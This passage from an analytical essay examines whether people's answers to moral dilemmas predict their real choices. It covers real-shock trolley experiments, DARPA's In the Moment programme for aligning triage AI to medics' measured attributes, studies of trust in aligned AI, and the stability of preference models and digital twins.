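In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) replaced the mice with people and the fake shocks with real ones. Across two studies, 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive a painful electric shock or give it to a third person instead. All three were confederates (people working with the researchers).

Bostyn describes the procedure in an essay, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later they came to the laboratory, where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. A participant could do nothing, or could walk over to the third person, make eye contact and push a button on that person's shoulder to redirect the shock. Participants then watched the shocks being delivered.

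This time the hypothetical answers did predict what people chose. The paper's abstract calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". Psychologists often use "moderate" for a correlation of about .30. If the correlation were that large and the choices split evenly, about 60 per cent of people in the top half of the hypothetical scores would redirect the shock, compared with 40 per cent in the bottom half. A difference of that size is useful for comparing large groups, but it would predict one participant's choice only a little better than chance.

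Bostyn and his colleagues had already identified a weakness of this design in 2018. The people in the chairs had agreed to be there, so they were not innocent bystanders in the usual sense, and participants who were unwilling to harm someone without consent had less reason to refuse. But the shocks hurt and the participants had to watch, so this experiment is the closest of these to the dilemmas on paper.

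In the first study, the researchers varied how close participants were to the people they might harm. This had no significant effect on participants' choices. It is the second time that behaviour has not shown the kind of difference found between people's answers to the hypothetical footbridge and switch dilemmas. The second study varied the gender of the three people, which also had no significant effect.

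### The second choice

After watching the shocks, participants made the same decision again about the same three people. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before."

Bostyn reports that the first decision gave no information about the second, even though two-thirds of people chose the same option twice. This can happen when one option is much more popular. If 79 per cent of people pick the more popular option each time, and their two choices are unrelated, then 2 × .79 × .21, or 33 per cent, will switch by chance.

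The second choice should not be treated as a repeat of the first. By then, some of the three had already suffered and others had not, and many participants thought that this mattered. If the choices are treated as repeats, their test-retest correlation is about zero, and the attenuation formula implies that nothing could predict such a choice. Yet the hypothetical answers did. Using the formula this way counts a change of answer as noise even when the person has a good reason for it.

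A battery of separate dilemmas cannot detect that reason. Suppose Ruth would shock one person to spare two. A system that learned this from her answers would shock the same person every time the dilemma was repeated, while Ruth might well alternate between shocking the one and shocking the two. Her priority for sparing the larger number could be real and still produce the wrong forecast, because no item in the battery said who had been shocked before.

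Other participants gave reasons that fit neither the utilitarian nor the deontological label. Some thought the single person was worse off because the pair at least had each other. One did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim and preferred to leave it to fate. Standard scoring would classify that participant as someone who respects the rule against harm.

### Five years later, for a dollar

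Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, describes the results with mice as mixed and uses money instead. In the Payoff-Trolley game, each bag on a track represents another participant's $1 bonus, and the trolley destroys any bag it hits. The person at the lever keeps their own dollar either way. The 301 online participants judged 15 versions, with up to five bags on each track, and knew that one version, drawn at random, would determine the actual bonuses.

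All of them had answered hypothetical life-and-death trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. Dickinson classed people as utilitarian if they chose the outcome with the smaller loss every time the two tracks differed. Those classed as utilitarian in the hypothetical dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely to be classed that way in the game, after controlling for age, sex and several other characteristics (one-tailed p = .003). Those who had once failed to pull the lever when it would have saved more people were 18 points more likely to let the trolley destroy more money than necessary (p = .035). Three other comparisons went in the same direction but were not significant at the conventional threshold.

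The game may not measure moral priorities, although it is impressive that the link lasts four or five years. Nine of the 12 versions that determine the utilitarian label pose no real dilemma, because either pulling the lever costs nobody anything, or doing nothing destroys less money and also avoids causing harm. Only the other three require a participant to take money from a few people to save it for more. If everyone were a perfect utilitarian but had a 1 per cent chance of clicking the wrong button each time, about 11 per cent would lose the label. People who read carefully in the first study probably also did so in the second, and that alone would produce some of the link.

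Dickinson's results give this suspicion some support. When he counted only the versions with money on both tracks, earlier utilitarian choices raised the chance of later ones by 7 percentage points (p = .058). The 18-point figure also depends on very few people, since only about 5 per cent of participants, or roughly 14, ever let the trolley destroy more money than necessary.

Cognitive reflection predicted choices in the game better than the other characteristics did. Dickinson measured it with six puzzles designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For each extra puzzle they solved, people were 3 percentage points more likely to be fully utilitarian and 6 points less likely to ever pull the lever when that would save no money overall. This could mean that reflective people care more about the total loss, or that they make fewer mistakes.

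Dickinson suggests that cognitive reflection may connect the hypothetical choices to the real ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because his analysis controlled for it and the hypothetical choices still predicted the real ones. The suggestion fits utilitarian choices especially badly. People who solved more cognitive reflection puzzles were less likely to be utilitarian in the hypothetical dilemmas, so reflection should have weakened the link.

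"Dark" personality traits, such as psychopathy and sadism, had predicted immoral choices in the hypothetical dilemmas but did not predict them in the game. In the mouse experiment, too, psychopathy was related to people's hypothetical answers but not to what they did. Callousness may affect what people are willing to say about imaginary deaths more than how they act. But in both experiments the great majority chose the smaller loss, which left few exceptions for any personality test to predict.

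The evidence from these experiments favours a weak link between dilemma answers and conduct over no link. The shock study, the best of them, found a link. The game also found one, but carelessness may have inflated it. The mouse experiment was too imprecise to rule one out. None comes close to showing that a battery can predict what a particular person will do.

### Judgement or conduct?

Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang defended hypothetical dilemmas by arguing that predicting behaviour is not their only purpose. Very few people will ever have to choose whom to sacrifice, they argued, but everyone judges those who do. Bostyn and Roets agreed that this makes the answers worth studying, but they think trolley-like choices are more common than Białek and colleagues suggest, since even a white lie does a small wrong for a greater good.

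The defence is stronger for a machine than for a person. Most people affected by a system that allocates kidneys will never allocate one themselves, but they will read about its decisions and approve or object. If a developer wants to know which policy patients and the public would accept, their judgements are the right thing to measure, and how they would act when given a button and a 20-second timer matters little. The average judgement may be enough for this, without individual scores.

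A system that has to predict what Ruth will do needs data on how she actually behaves instead, including her lapses. Similarly, a hospital that wants to know how often its night staff will depart from the allocation rules will learn more from a record of what they did last month than from their opinion of the rules.

The difficult case is a system that decides on Ruth's behalf, because it could copy either her judgement or her conduct. Conduct is not always the more sincere expression of a person's values, although economists often trust it over what people say. Stating a preference requires no sacrifice, and Bostyn and his colleagues suggest that people may answer hypothetical dilemmas partly to look virtuous. But someone who says she would give up money to spare a stranger pain, and then keeps the money, has probably given in to temptation rather than discovered that the stranger matters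 less than she thought. She might be horrified to learn that a machine deciding for her had copied that choice.

The people who switched at the second shock, by contrast, had noticed something that the hypothetical dilemmas left out, and most of them could say what it was. In their case conduct is the better guide, and a system that kept to the earlier answers would miss a consideration that Ruth cares about. The choice between judgement and conduct therefore depends on why they differ, and a record of answers and acts does not include the reason.

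It is hard to tell why 84 per cent of students pressed the button in the mouse experiment. Seeing five live animals may have made the suffering more vivid than a written description could, in which case the students' actions were better informed than their answers. Or the countdown and the watching experimenter may have pressured them into acting. A researcher could bring the students back a week later, without the timer, and ask what someone else in that room ought to do. If most still favoured pressing, the case for following their conduct rather than their answers would be much stronger.

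## A test case: aligning AI to the measured attributes of medics

The US military has tried to build an AI that makes hard decisions as a particular person would. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a programme, In the Moment, that planned to give trusted people difficult scenarios, record how their priorities were distributed, and compare an algorithm's answers to the same scenarios with that distribution. The first subject was battlefield triage, in which medics short of staff and supplies choose whom to treat first. Experts often disagree about these choices, so developers have no agreed set of right answers on which to train a system. DARPA's hypothesis is that medics will be more willing to delegate to an AI that shares their priorities.

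DARPA (2023) contracted Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology (SoarTech) to measure the medics' attributes, Kitware and Parallax to build the AI, and CACI to test whether people trust it.

### The attributes

The programme scores people on "key decision-maker attributes". DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for research applicants, defines one as a factor, other than competence, that shapes an expert's decision in a difficult case, such as a value or how much information the expert needs before deciding.

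The list has changed several times. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, started with six attributes: following protocol, treating people alike, avoiding risk, staying with the current patient, rewarding moral merit and saving the most people. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios and labelled the options as high or low on an attribute. The researchers then told language models to answer as a high or low scorer would. Their best model, a version of Llama 2, gave the intended answer 83 per cent of the time for high targets and 86 per cent for low ones, compared with about half the time without instructions. Because the labels came from the scenario writers, this is useful evidence that a model can recognise a definition in a story, but it does not show whether medics differ consistently on these attributes.

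The later studies with medics used other attributes. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) describe work by SoarTech, which settled on the first two attributes in the table. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report CACI's later evaluation, which used the other four.

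| Attribute | What a high scorer tends to do |
|---|---|
| Volume of life | Save as many people as possible |
| Quality of life | Treat patients who are likely to function well afterwards |
| Merit focus | Take into account who is to blame for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Put members of her own unit first |
| Personal safety | Protect herself when the scene is dangerous |
| Search or stay | Look for more casualties instead of treating the ones she has |

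An attribute's name can cover more than one motive. Cohn and colleagues describe a medic who scores low on volume of life as someone who concentrates on the worst wounded and is influenced by immediate or emotional considerations. But a medic might also treat the worst wounded first because her protocol requires it, or because she thinks the others can wait. All three medics would get the same low score, just as Ruth, Sam and Omar could all push the stranger for different reasons.

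### From answers to an alignment score

SoarTech calls its questions "probes". A typical probe shows two casualties and offers five courses of action that express one attribute to different degrees. Suppose that Ruth, a combat medic, answers 12 probes, each with only two options to keep the arithmetic simple. She can treat several moderately wounded soldiers, which is the high answer on volume of life, or devote everything to one critical case. She gives the high answer nine times.

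Cohn and colleagues represent a person as a probability distribution instead of a single score, so Ruth's profile is 75 per cent high and 25 per cent low. For finer scales they use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each answer and sums the curves. This gives a smooth profile even from few answers, but the smoothing adds no information about Ruth.

The next step is to compare her profile with an AI's, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is Ruth's distribution, Q is the AI's and M is the average of the two, then:

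divergence = ½ × sum of P × log₂(P / M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q / M)

The sums run over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common, so subtracting it from 1 gives an alignment score.

If an AI always gives the high answer, the average distribution M is 87.5 per cent high and 12.5 per cent low. Ruth's sum is .75 × log₂(.75 / .875) + .25 × log₂(.25 / .125), or .083. The AI's sum is log₂(1 / .875), or .193. The average of the two sums is a divergence of .14, so the alignment score is .86. A second AI that answers by coin flip has a divergence of only .05 and a score of .95.

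The coin-flipping AI therefore scores as more similar to Ruth than the first AI does, although it agrees with her on only about half the probes and the first AI agrees with her on three-quarters. A third AI could give nine high answers and three low ones, as Ruth did, but give the low ones on three different probes. It would score a perfect 1 and still disagree with her on six of the 12 probes, because the measure compares only how often two decision-makers give high and low answers, not which patients they give them for.

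This makes it harder to claim that the attributes are stable traits. Cohn and colleagues accept that a medic's behaviour will vary. In their example, a medic who wants to save the most lives starts with the patients who have the best odds, then turns to the critical ones once enough people are safe. They think both choices express the same unchanged attribute. That is sensible, and it resembles the behaviour of the participants who switched at the second shock to spread the pain. But a researcher has to say in advance which switches the attribute predicts, or any inconsistent behaviour could be explained as consistent with it. Ruth's profile can't show whether her answers were consistent in this way, because it contains her three low answers without the circumstances that led to them.

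An AI can also be too consistent. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a system in which a language model rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and a distance calculation picks the option closest to the target. If Ruth's target is .75 and the options rate .9 and .2, the system will always pick the first, whereas Ruth might sometimes pick the second. The system's consistency is an improvement if her exceptions are mistakes, but she may have reasons for them, in which case the system leaves out something she cares about.

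### SoarTech's three studies

In the first study, ten medical professionals and laypeople worked through three stories and gave a total of 28 answers to probes. Experts scored the answers for willingness to deny care, quality of life and the success of the mission. Cohn and colleagues found clusters in the scores and concluded that distinct decision-making styles exist. This is thin evidence, because each point in their scatter plot is a single answer rather than a person, so the clusters might partly reflect differences between the probes.

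A small internal test then compared ways of representing a target. When the target was a single number, alignment scores mostly fell between .3 and .5, even for AI decisions that the team had designed to match it perfectly. Representing the target as a distribution spread the scores out, and the team adopted this method. A wider spread makes it easier to detect any link between alignment and trust.

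The first proper test had 32 participants, including military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics. They answered probes about two attributes, volume and quality of life. They then reviewed the decisions of anonymous decision-makers and rated how far they trusted them, without knowing whether they were people or machines. Some of the decision-makers were language models prompted to be high or low on an attribute, while others retrieved and adapted decisions from past cases. Alignment between participant and decision-maker did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

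A study of this size could easily miss a modest link between alignment and trust. With one alignment score and one trust rating per participant, it would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about .48, but a much smaller chance of detecting one of .20. Repeated ratings help, but not enough to make the null result decisive. The profiles were also imprecise. SoarTech had estimated needing 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but used about 12 per attribute.

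For the third study it cut the number to six. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a set of probes with a reliability of .80 at 30 items would have about .62 at 12 and .44 at six. With so few items, a single medic's profile depends largely on chance. If Ruth has a .75 probability of giving the high answer each time, she will give it six times out of six in 18 per cent of cases, and three times or fewer in 17 per cent. The same test could make her look like someone who always maximises lives or like someone with no clear preference.

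Alignment did predict trust and delegation for volume of life in this study, but the results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent. Besides shortening the scenarios, the team had added estimates of injury severity to help participants see the trade-off, shown them the options the AI had rejected, and tried a new way of building profiles from few answers. Any of these changes might have helped, so the result for volume of life doesn't show that six probes are enough.

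SoarTech then developed another scoring method, based on how a calibration group had answered the same probes. Suppose that on one probe 90 per cent of people who are high on volume of life treat the larger group, as do 60 per cent of people who are low on it. On a second probe the figures are 50 and 10 per cent. If Ruth treats the larger group on the first probe, the odds that she is a high scorer rise by a factor of 1.5. If she does so on the second, they rise by a factor of five. If an expert had given both answers the same fixed score, Ruth's score would not reflect this difference.

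With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new scoring method is better in principle, but the team devised it after the quality-of-life attribute had performed badly, then applied it to the same data. Only a new sample could show whether the improvement was more than a chance fit to that data. CACI's later evaluation used different attributes, so it didn't test this.

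### Sixty-four military medics

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. After measuring each person's attributes, they chose the available AI targets that matched the person most and least closely. Participants then saw decisions by an aligned AI, a misaligned AI and a baseline AI not set to any profile, and rated their trust in each.

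Trust rose with alignment, with a correlation of .22 when the AI matched people on one attribute and .23 when it matched them on several. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .22 means about 57 per cent of the AIs in the top half for alignment will be in the top half for trust, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Showing people their closest and most distant matches also makes the correlation larger than it would be among more ordinary systems. If the AIs had differed half as much in alignment, with everything else the same, the correlation would have been about .11. The design is good for detecting a link, but it exaggerates how much alignment would matter to a medic choosing between two fairly similar products.

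In the programme's most impressive result, participants chose the aligned AI over the baseline in 85 per cent of forced choices. According to Kitware, that was the goal for the programme's second phase, up from 60 per cent. The figure is compatible with a correlation of .22, because a forced choice counts a slight preference the same as a strong one, while trust ratings also depend on how generously each person uses the scale. The 85 per cent also doesn't show how many medics would delegate, because someone who wouldn't trust either AI with a patient still had to pick one, just as Moral Machine users had to choose even if they would rather have treated everyone equally.

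Alignment can also predict trust when all medics, whatever their own priorities, place more trust in the AI that matches the majority. Suppose 80 per cent of medics would treat the victim of an attack before the attacker, and every medic gives an AI that does this a trust rating of 4 out of 5 and an AI that does the reverse a rating of 2. The first AI is aligned with 80 per cent of medics and the second with 20 per cent, so aligned AIs average 3.6 and misaligned AIs average 2.4, even though no medic's trust depends on a match with their own profile.

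McVay and colleagues report that the difference in alignment between the aligned and baseline AIs was greater than the variation in people's attribute scores. This suggests that Kitware can steer its systems well, but it may also mean that an AI set to the average medic would have beaten the baseline nearly as often as a personal one. To find out, researchers could compare how much the medics an AI matches and the medics it doesn't match trust that same AI, or offer everyone an average-medic AI as a fourth option.

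### Triage in virtual reality

The programme also checked its scores against behaviour in a virtual mass-casualty scene, where participants could move around and treat patients freely. McVay and colleagues report that the attribute assessment predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, their evacuation decisions and how they tagged the wounded. They also list effects involving proximity and the appearance of a threat.

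This is the most relevant evidence for validity in the programme, because it links answers on a screen to behaviour in something closer to the real task. But McVay and colleagues list the effects without their sizes, so readers can't tell whether the correlation for treatment order, for example, is .50, which would be strong for a dilemma battery, or .15, which would be about as weak as the links in the trolley experiments. Four attributes and five kinds of behaviour also make 20 possible links, and on average one would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance.

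Skill also complicates the comparison, because a medic who treats a lightly wounded soldier before a dying stranger may favour her own unit or may have misjudged the wounds. Virtual triage can test competence. Kman, Way and colleagues tested first responders this way at a simulated subway bombing in *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Accuracy*.

Neither McVay and colleagues nor Cohn and colleagues report a test-retest correlation, and the SoarTech team lists studying profiles over time as future work. The omission matters more for this use than for most, because a medic might take the assessment in training and go into combat a year later, after her first deployment has changed her mind about whom to save. Without a second measurement, nobody can tell how much of her profile still describes her.

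*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, describes a British test of the programme's methods in October 2025. Dstl measured merit, affiliation, quality of life and quantity of life, first on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. The results could show whether the same medics score high in both settings, and whether the SoarTech results for quality of life hold up in new people.

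### Shared priorities or familiar choices?

Ruth can see whom an AI treats but not its attributes, and she may trust it simply because it makes the same choices she did. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, studied this simpler kind of alignment in 263 civilians with no triage training. Participants chose between casualties in four scenarios. They then saw a decision-maker face a similar choice, with the injury, cause and gender changed to make the resemblance less obvious. The alignment score depended only on whether the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant or the opposite one.

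Agreement correlated .22 with trust among the 45 participants from Amazon's MTurk and .15 among the 218 from Reddit. McVay and colleagues also found a correlation of .22, using a full attribute assessment. The samples and ratings differ too much for a precise comparison, and because Smith and colleagues varied the details of the cases, a shared priority could also have contributed to their result. But knowing only whether an AI made the same choice as Ruth seems to predict her trust about as well as measuring her attributes does.

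A direct test would separate the effect of matching profiles on trust from the effect of matching decisions. In the worked example, the third AI has exactly Ruth's profile but disagrees with her on half the patients, while the AI that always gives the high answer has a different profile but agrees with her on three-quarters of them. If medics trusted the third AI more, a matching profile would add to trust independently of how often decisions match. If they trusted the always-high AI more, the programme could replace its profiles with a count of matching decisions, at least for predicting trust.

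People also care about the reasons behind a decision. In an experiment reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people filled in a values questionnaire and then compared three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for work. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and appealed to those values. The second recommended the same option for the opposing reason. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the other option. People picked the third adviser 40 per cent of the time, the first 31 per cent and the second 29 per cent.

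Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative view grounded in what they care about. Another possible explanation is a weakness in the questionnaire. The researchers inferred each person's favoured option from value scores without asking which one they would choose, so some participants may have liked the "opposing" advice because it was what they would have done anyway.

The preference for the third adviser disappeared when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, and they didn't reliably prefer any kind of match. Their willingness to use an adviser at all changed most. They declined 12 per cent of the time when they would only consult it and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical and very different from battlefield decisions, and participants couldn't see how the advisers would handle them. Still, the refusals are a reason to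 be careful with the programme's 85 per cent, which comes from choices in which refusing was not an option.

### What trust can show about a score

In Cronbach and Meehl's framework, a link with trust could count as evidence for validity. If people trust those who share their priorities, and if the scores measure priorities, then alignment on the scores should predict trust. McVay and colleagues' result fits this prediction, which gives the theory some support.

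The credit is small because many other theories make the same prediction. Suppose the larger group of casualties always appears first on the screen and Ruth, who is tired, always takes the first option. Her score for volume of life will be high. An AI set to that score will also treat the larger group, and Ruth will recognise its decisions as hers and trust it. Alignment would then predict trust even though the score measured only her habit of clicking on the first option. Anything that produces similar answers, including shared training, can produce this link between alignment and trust.

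Distrust is just as hard to interpret. A medic who protects herself under fire might recognise her priorities in an AI and still distrust it, either because she would rather hand her patients to somebody braver or because she thinks no machine should decide who lives. Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bigman and Gray in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, along with later work that found the opposite preference. Because SoarTech's participants did not know they might be judging a machine, their ratings don't show how such preferences would affect their trust.

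DARPA told applicants in 2025 that it is also looking for attributes that are "predictive of trust". Choosing attributes this way is reasonable if the aim is delegation, but researchers who try many attributes and keep the ones that predict trust cannot then cite that prediction as independent evidence that the attributes are real. They would need to test the attributes on new people, preferably against an outcome other than trust, such as what medics do in the virtual scene.

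*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust". A match with Ruth is not enough to establish that trust. If she overestimates the survival chances of people with chest wounds, an AI that copies her will make the same mistake, and she will find its decisions reasonable. Cohn and colleagues raise a moral version of this problem. An AI aligned to a medic with a strong quality-of-life priority might neglect patients with severe disabilities, so they want personal profiles to operate within medical doctrine and ethical limits.

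### The case for the programme

The people running In the Moment could answer that they are building a tool, not a theory of personality. When casualties outnumber medics, a person or a machine has to set priorities, and a system given no explicit standard will still apply one learned from its training data. Explicit attributes at least let a commander see the standard and change it. Kitware's systems do respond to these settings. McVay and colleagues found that the aligned AI matched its target significantly better than the baseline did on all four attributes, on several combinations of them and on profiles taken from real participants. The results held across different language models.

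Dstl hopes that an AI with an experienced medic's principles could help treat larger groups of people more quickly. McVay and colleagues suggest an emergency back-up for medics, or a system that helps represent a patient's own treatment priorities. For some of these purposes, a rough profile may be better than none. If an AI's profile of Ruth shows only that she strongly favours saving the larger number, it could be useful in clear cases, even if it can't predict her choices in close ones.

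This defence works best for steering an AI and for finding out which systems medics prefer. It gives less support to the claim that the target is a lasting feature of the medic, and DARPA has not treated that claim as settled. In August 2025, after the programme's second phase had begun, DARPA's *SBIR* call asked small businesses to "validate the scientific hypothesis" that decisions can be meaningfully linked to these attributes and that the attributes are "identifiable and measurable". The call covers more than triage and does not evaluate the studies of medics, but it presents as a hypothesis what the SoarTech paper assumes. DARPA also told applicants, "We need to understand what to align to," and its programme page, *In the Moment*, gives the lack of methods for quantifying individual decision-making as a reason for the research.

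## What unstable answers mean for aligning a system

The studies of In the Moment don't report measuring any medic twice, so they can't show what happens to a system when the person it copies starts giving different answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested this with kidney patients by fitting models to people's choices and checking how well the models predicted the same people's later choices.

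### Unstable answers and unstable models

Keswani and colleagues' study is a larger version of the one by Boerstler and colleagues. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as life-years gained and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other in the easiest two of these pairs, while the features were evenly split in the hardest two.

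On average, participants gave their less frequent answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The paper describes this as how often people changed their response, but its formula counts departures from each person's more frequent answer. Two answers from the same person to the same pair would differ more often, up to about 11 per cent of the time for the most stable pair and 32 per cent for the least stable.

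Ruth's answers can be unstable even if her weights are fixed, and they can also stay the same after her weights change. If she stops caring how much patients used to drink, a model fitted to her fifth session will differ from one fitted to her first. But she may still give the same answers to the six repeated pairs if other features decide them.

To measure this second kind of instability, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs:

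model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two of Ruth's models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and chance would produce 50 per cent, her model stability is .3 / .5 = .6. The researchers then split the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
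| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The two measures correlated .65, so people who were stable on one tended to be stable on the other. Noise alone could produce much of this pattern, since inconsistent answers also make the fitted models differ between sessions. Attendance may also affect the model stability score, which adds up the agreement between successive sessions, so someone who came five times gets four terms and someone who came three times gets only two. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, they may have classed some participants as unstable partly because those participants dropped out.

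Keswani and colleagues also report that the least stable group substantially changed the importance of different features over time. Their evidence is a correlation of .74 between session number and a measure of change, but that measure is a running total of squared changes, so it can never go down. Better evidence of drift is that two models of the same person agreed slightly less when more time had passed between the sessions (a correlation of −.12, although the paper's text calls it positive). A constant level of noise would not produce this pattern, but the correlation is weak.

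### Errors and how they grow

For each participant, the researchers trained small neural networks on 80 per cent of the answers and tested them on the rest. With a network based on the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Some of the gap may be automatic, because the repeated pairs made up a fifth of each session and a stable person's answers to them are easy to predict, but this could account for only a few points.

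The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. Its error rate was only 0.05 higher for the least stable group. The model had no information about whose answer it was predicting, so it could not learn what was distinctive about the stable participants. It made more mistakes than the personal models in all four groups, so it isn't the better choice even for unstable people.

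Predictions for the least stable group also got worse over time. Errors rose with the number of choices since training for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and the result for the second session narrowly missed significance (p = .06). In a regression for models trained on the first session, the error rate starts at about 24 per cent for the least stable group and 14 per cent for the most stable. Each tenfold increase in the number of choices since training adds about 3 percentage points for the least stable group and 1 for the most stable.

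The poor predictions of the last session could be due to drift or fatigue. If people's priorities drift, a model trained on the last session should also predict the first session badly. If people get careless as they tire, the last session should be the hardest to predict, whichever session the model was trained on. Using later sessions to predict earlier ones would separate the two explanations, but the researchers report only predictions of later sessions from earlier ones.

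### The noise ceiling

If Ruth sometimes contradicts herself, even a perfect model of her will make mistakes. The best accuracy a model of her can reach is called the noise ceiling. A higher error rate for people with unstable answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model fails to capture something about them.

Suppose that a test has 100 new pairs. On 60 of them Ruth has a clear favourite, whom she picks 98 per cent of the time. The other 40 are close calls, and she picks her usual favourite 65 per cent of the time. A perfect model always predicts the favourite, so its accuracy is:

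.60 × .98 + .40 × .65 = .85

Researchers rarely know these probabilities, so they usually compare a model's accuracy with the person's retest accuracy. By the formula for how often two answers disagree, Ruth's retest accuracy over the 100 pairs would be .79. This is below the ceiling because both of Ruth's answers contain noise, while the model's prediction contains none. A model with an accuracy of .79 would therefore seem to predict Ruth's answers as well as she does, although a better model could score six percentage points higher.

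Studies that use language models to simulate individuals compare the model's accuracy with people's consistency in answering the same questions twice. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three waves, then repeated 88 of them about two weeks later. A language model that had read a person's other answers predicted their answers to the repeated questions with 71.7 per cent accuracy, counting partial credit for near misses. People matched their own earlier answers with 81.7 per cent accuracy, so the model achieved about 88 per cent of the retest benchmark.

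Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. In an early version of the study, simulations of these people predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85 per cent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers. The latest version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, does better. Given a person's interview and survey answers, the model predicted 72.8 per cent of answers to other questions on the survey, while people repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers when retested. An open-weight model that the researchers fine-tuned on other participants' data reached 75.2 per cent.

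Dividing by the retest figure makes these results look better than they are, because even a prediction that ignores the individual gets most questions right. The last column below shows each simulation's improvement over such a prediction as a share of the retest's improvement over it.

| Simulation | Accuracy | Ignoring the individual | Own retest | Accuracy ÷ retest | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
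| Toubia and colleagues | 71.7% | 59.2% (random guess) | 81.7% | 88% | 56% |
| Park and colleagues, interview and survey | 72.8% | 59.3% (commonest answer) | 79.5% | 92% | 67% |
| Park and colleagues, fine-tuned | 75.2% | 59.3% (commonest answer) | 79.5% | 95% | 79% |

Getting two-thirds or more of the way is still impressive, and the simulations do capture individuals to some extent. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographic facts, its answers agreed more with those of a simulation of no particular person (75 per cent) than with the real person's (61 per cent). When the model had the person's interview and survey answers, its answers agreed more with the person's (73 against 64 per cent).

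The simulations did much worse at predicting choices that involved real money. Participants played five economic games, including one in which they could share money with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the richest information were off by .29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by .28, and people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by .21. The two-hour interviews therefore added nothing useful for predicting how a person would treat others when money was at stake.

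Digital twins can also be more rational than the people they copy. Toubia and colleagues asked about a vaccine that kills 5 per cent of those who take it but prevents a flu that would kill 10 per cent. About 45 per cent of people refused it, but only 4 per cent of their twins did. A system built on those twins would badly underestimate how many people object to causing harm even when it prevents greater harm.

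Later work on the same participants is mostly discouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that the twins largely failed to reproduce people's responses in 19 new studies. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) acknowledges that any twin loses information about the person and requires only that it be close enough to be useful. That standard may be reasonable for market research, but it is less reassuring for a system that allocates kidneys on Ruth's behalf.

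### Which answer should the system follow?

Suppose Ruth favours patients with dependents in her first session but ignores whether patients have dependents by her fifth. A developer could align a system to her earlier answers, her later answers or an average, or could ask her to reflect and use the answers she then gives.

Using Ruth's earlier answers makes sense if she got tired. The two groups with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and Keswani and colleagues suggest mental fatigue as one explanation. If that is right, the first session is the best guide to what Ruth thinks when she considers all the features of a dilemma.

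But they also suggest that people may start with complicated rules and simplify them as they work out what matters to them. In that case, Ruth's later answers are better because she has learned something about her own values. The choices look the same under either explanation, so a developer who has nothing else can't tell which sessions to trust.

Averaging is best if the changes in Ruth's answers are random errors around a fixed priority, because it uses all the data and the errors partly cancel. But if she has changed her mind, the average gives dependents half their original weight, which may never have been her view.

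When a person's answers change through both noise and lasting shifts in opinion, the best forecast lies between averaging all the answers equally and using only the latest. Rehren's three sittings with trolley dilemmas suggested that about 22 per cent of the variance in week-to-week changes was lasting and the rest was noise. If lasting changes of that size occur every week, the best forecast of a person's current opinion still gives about half the weight to the latest answer, a quarter to the one before, an eighth to the one before that, and so on. But this only forecasts what Ruth thinks now, and it would follow a lasting change just as closely if a misleading advertisement had caused it.

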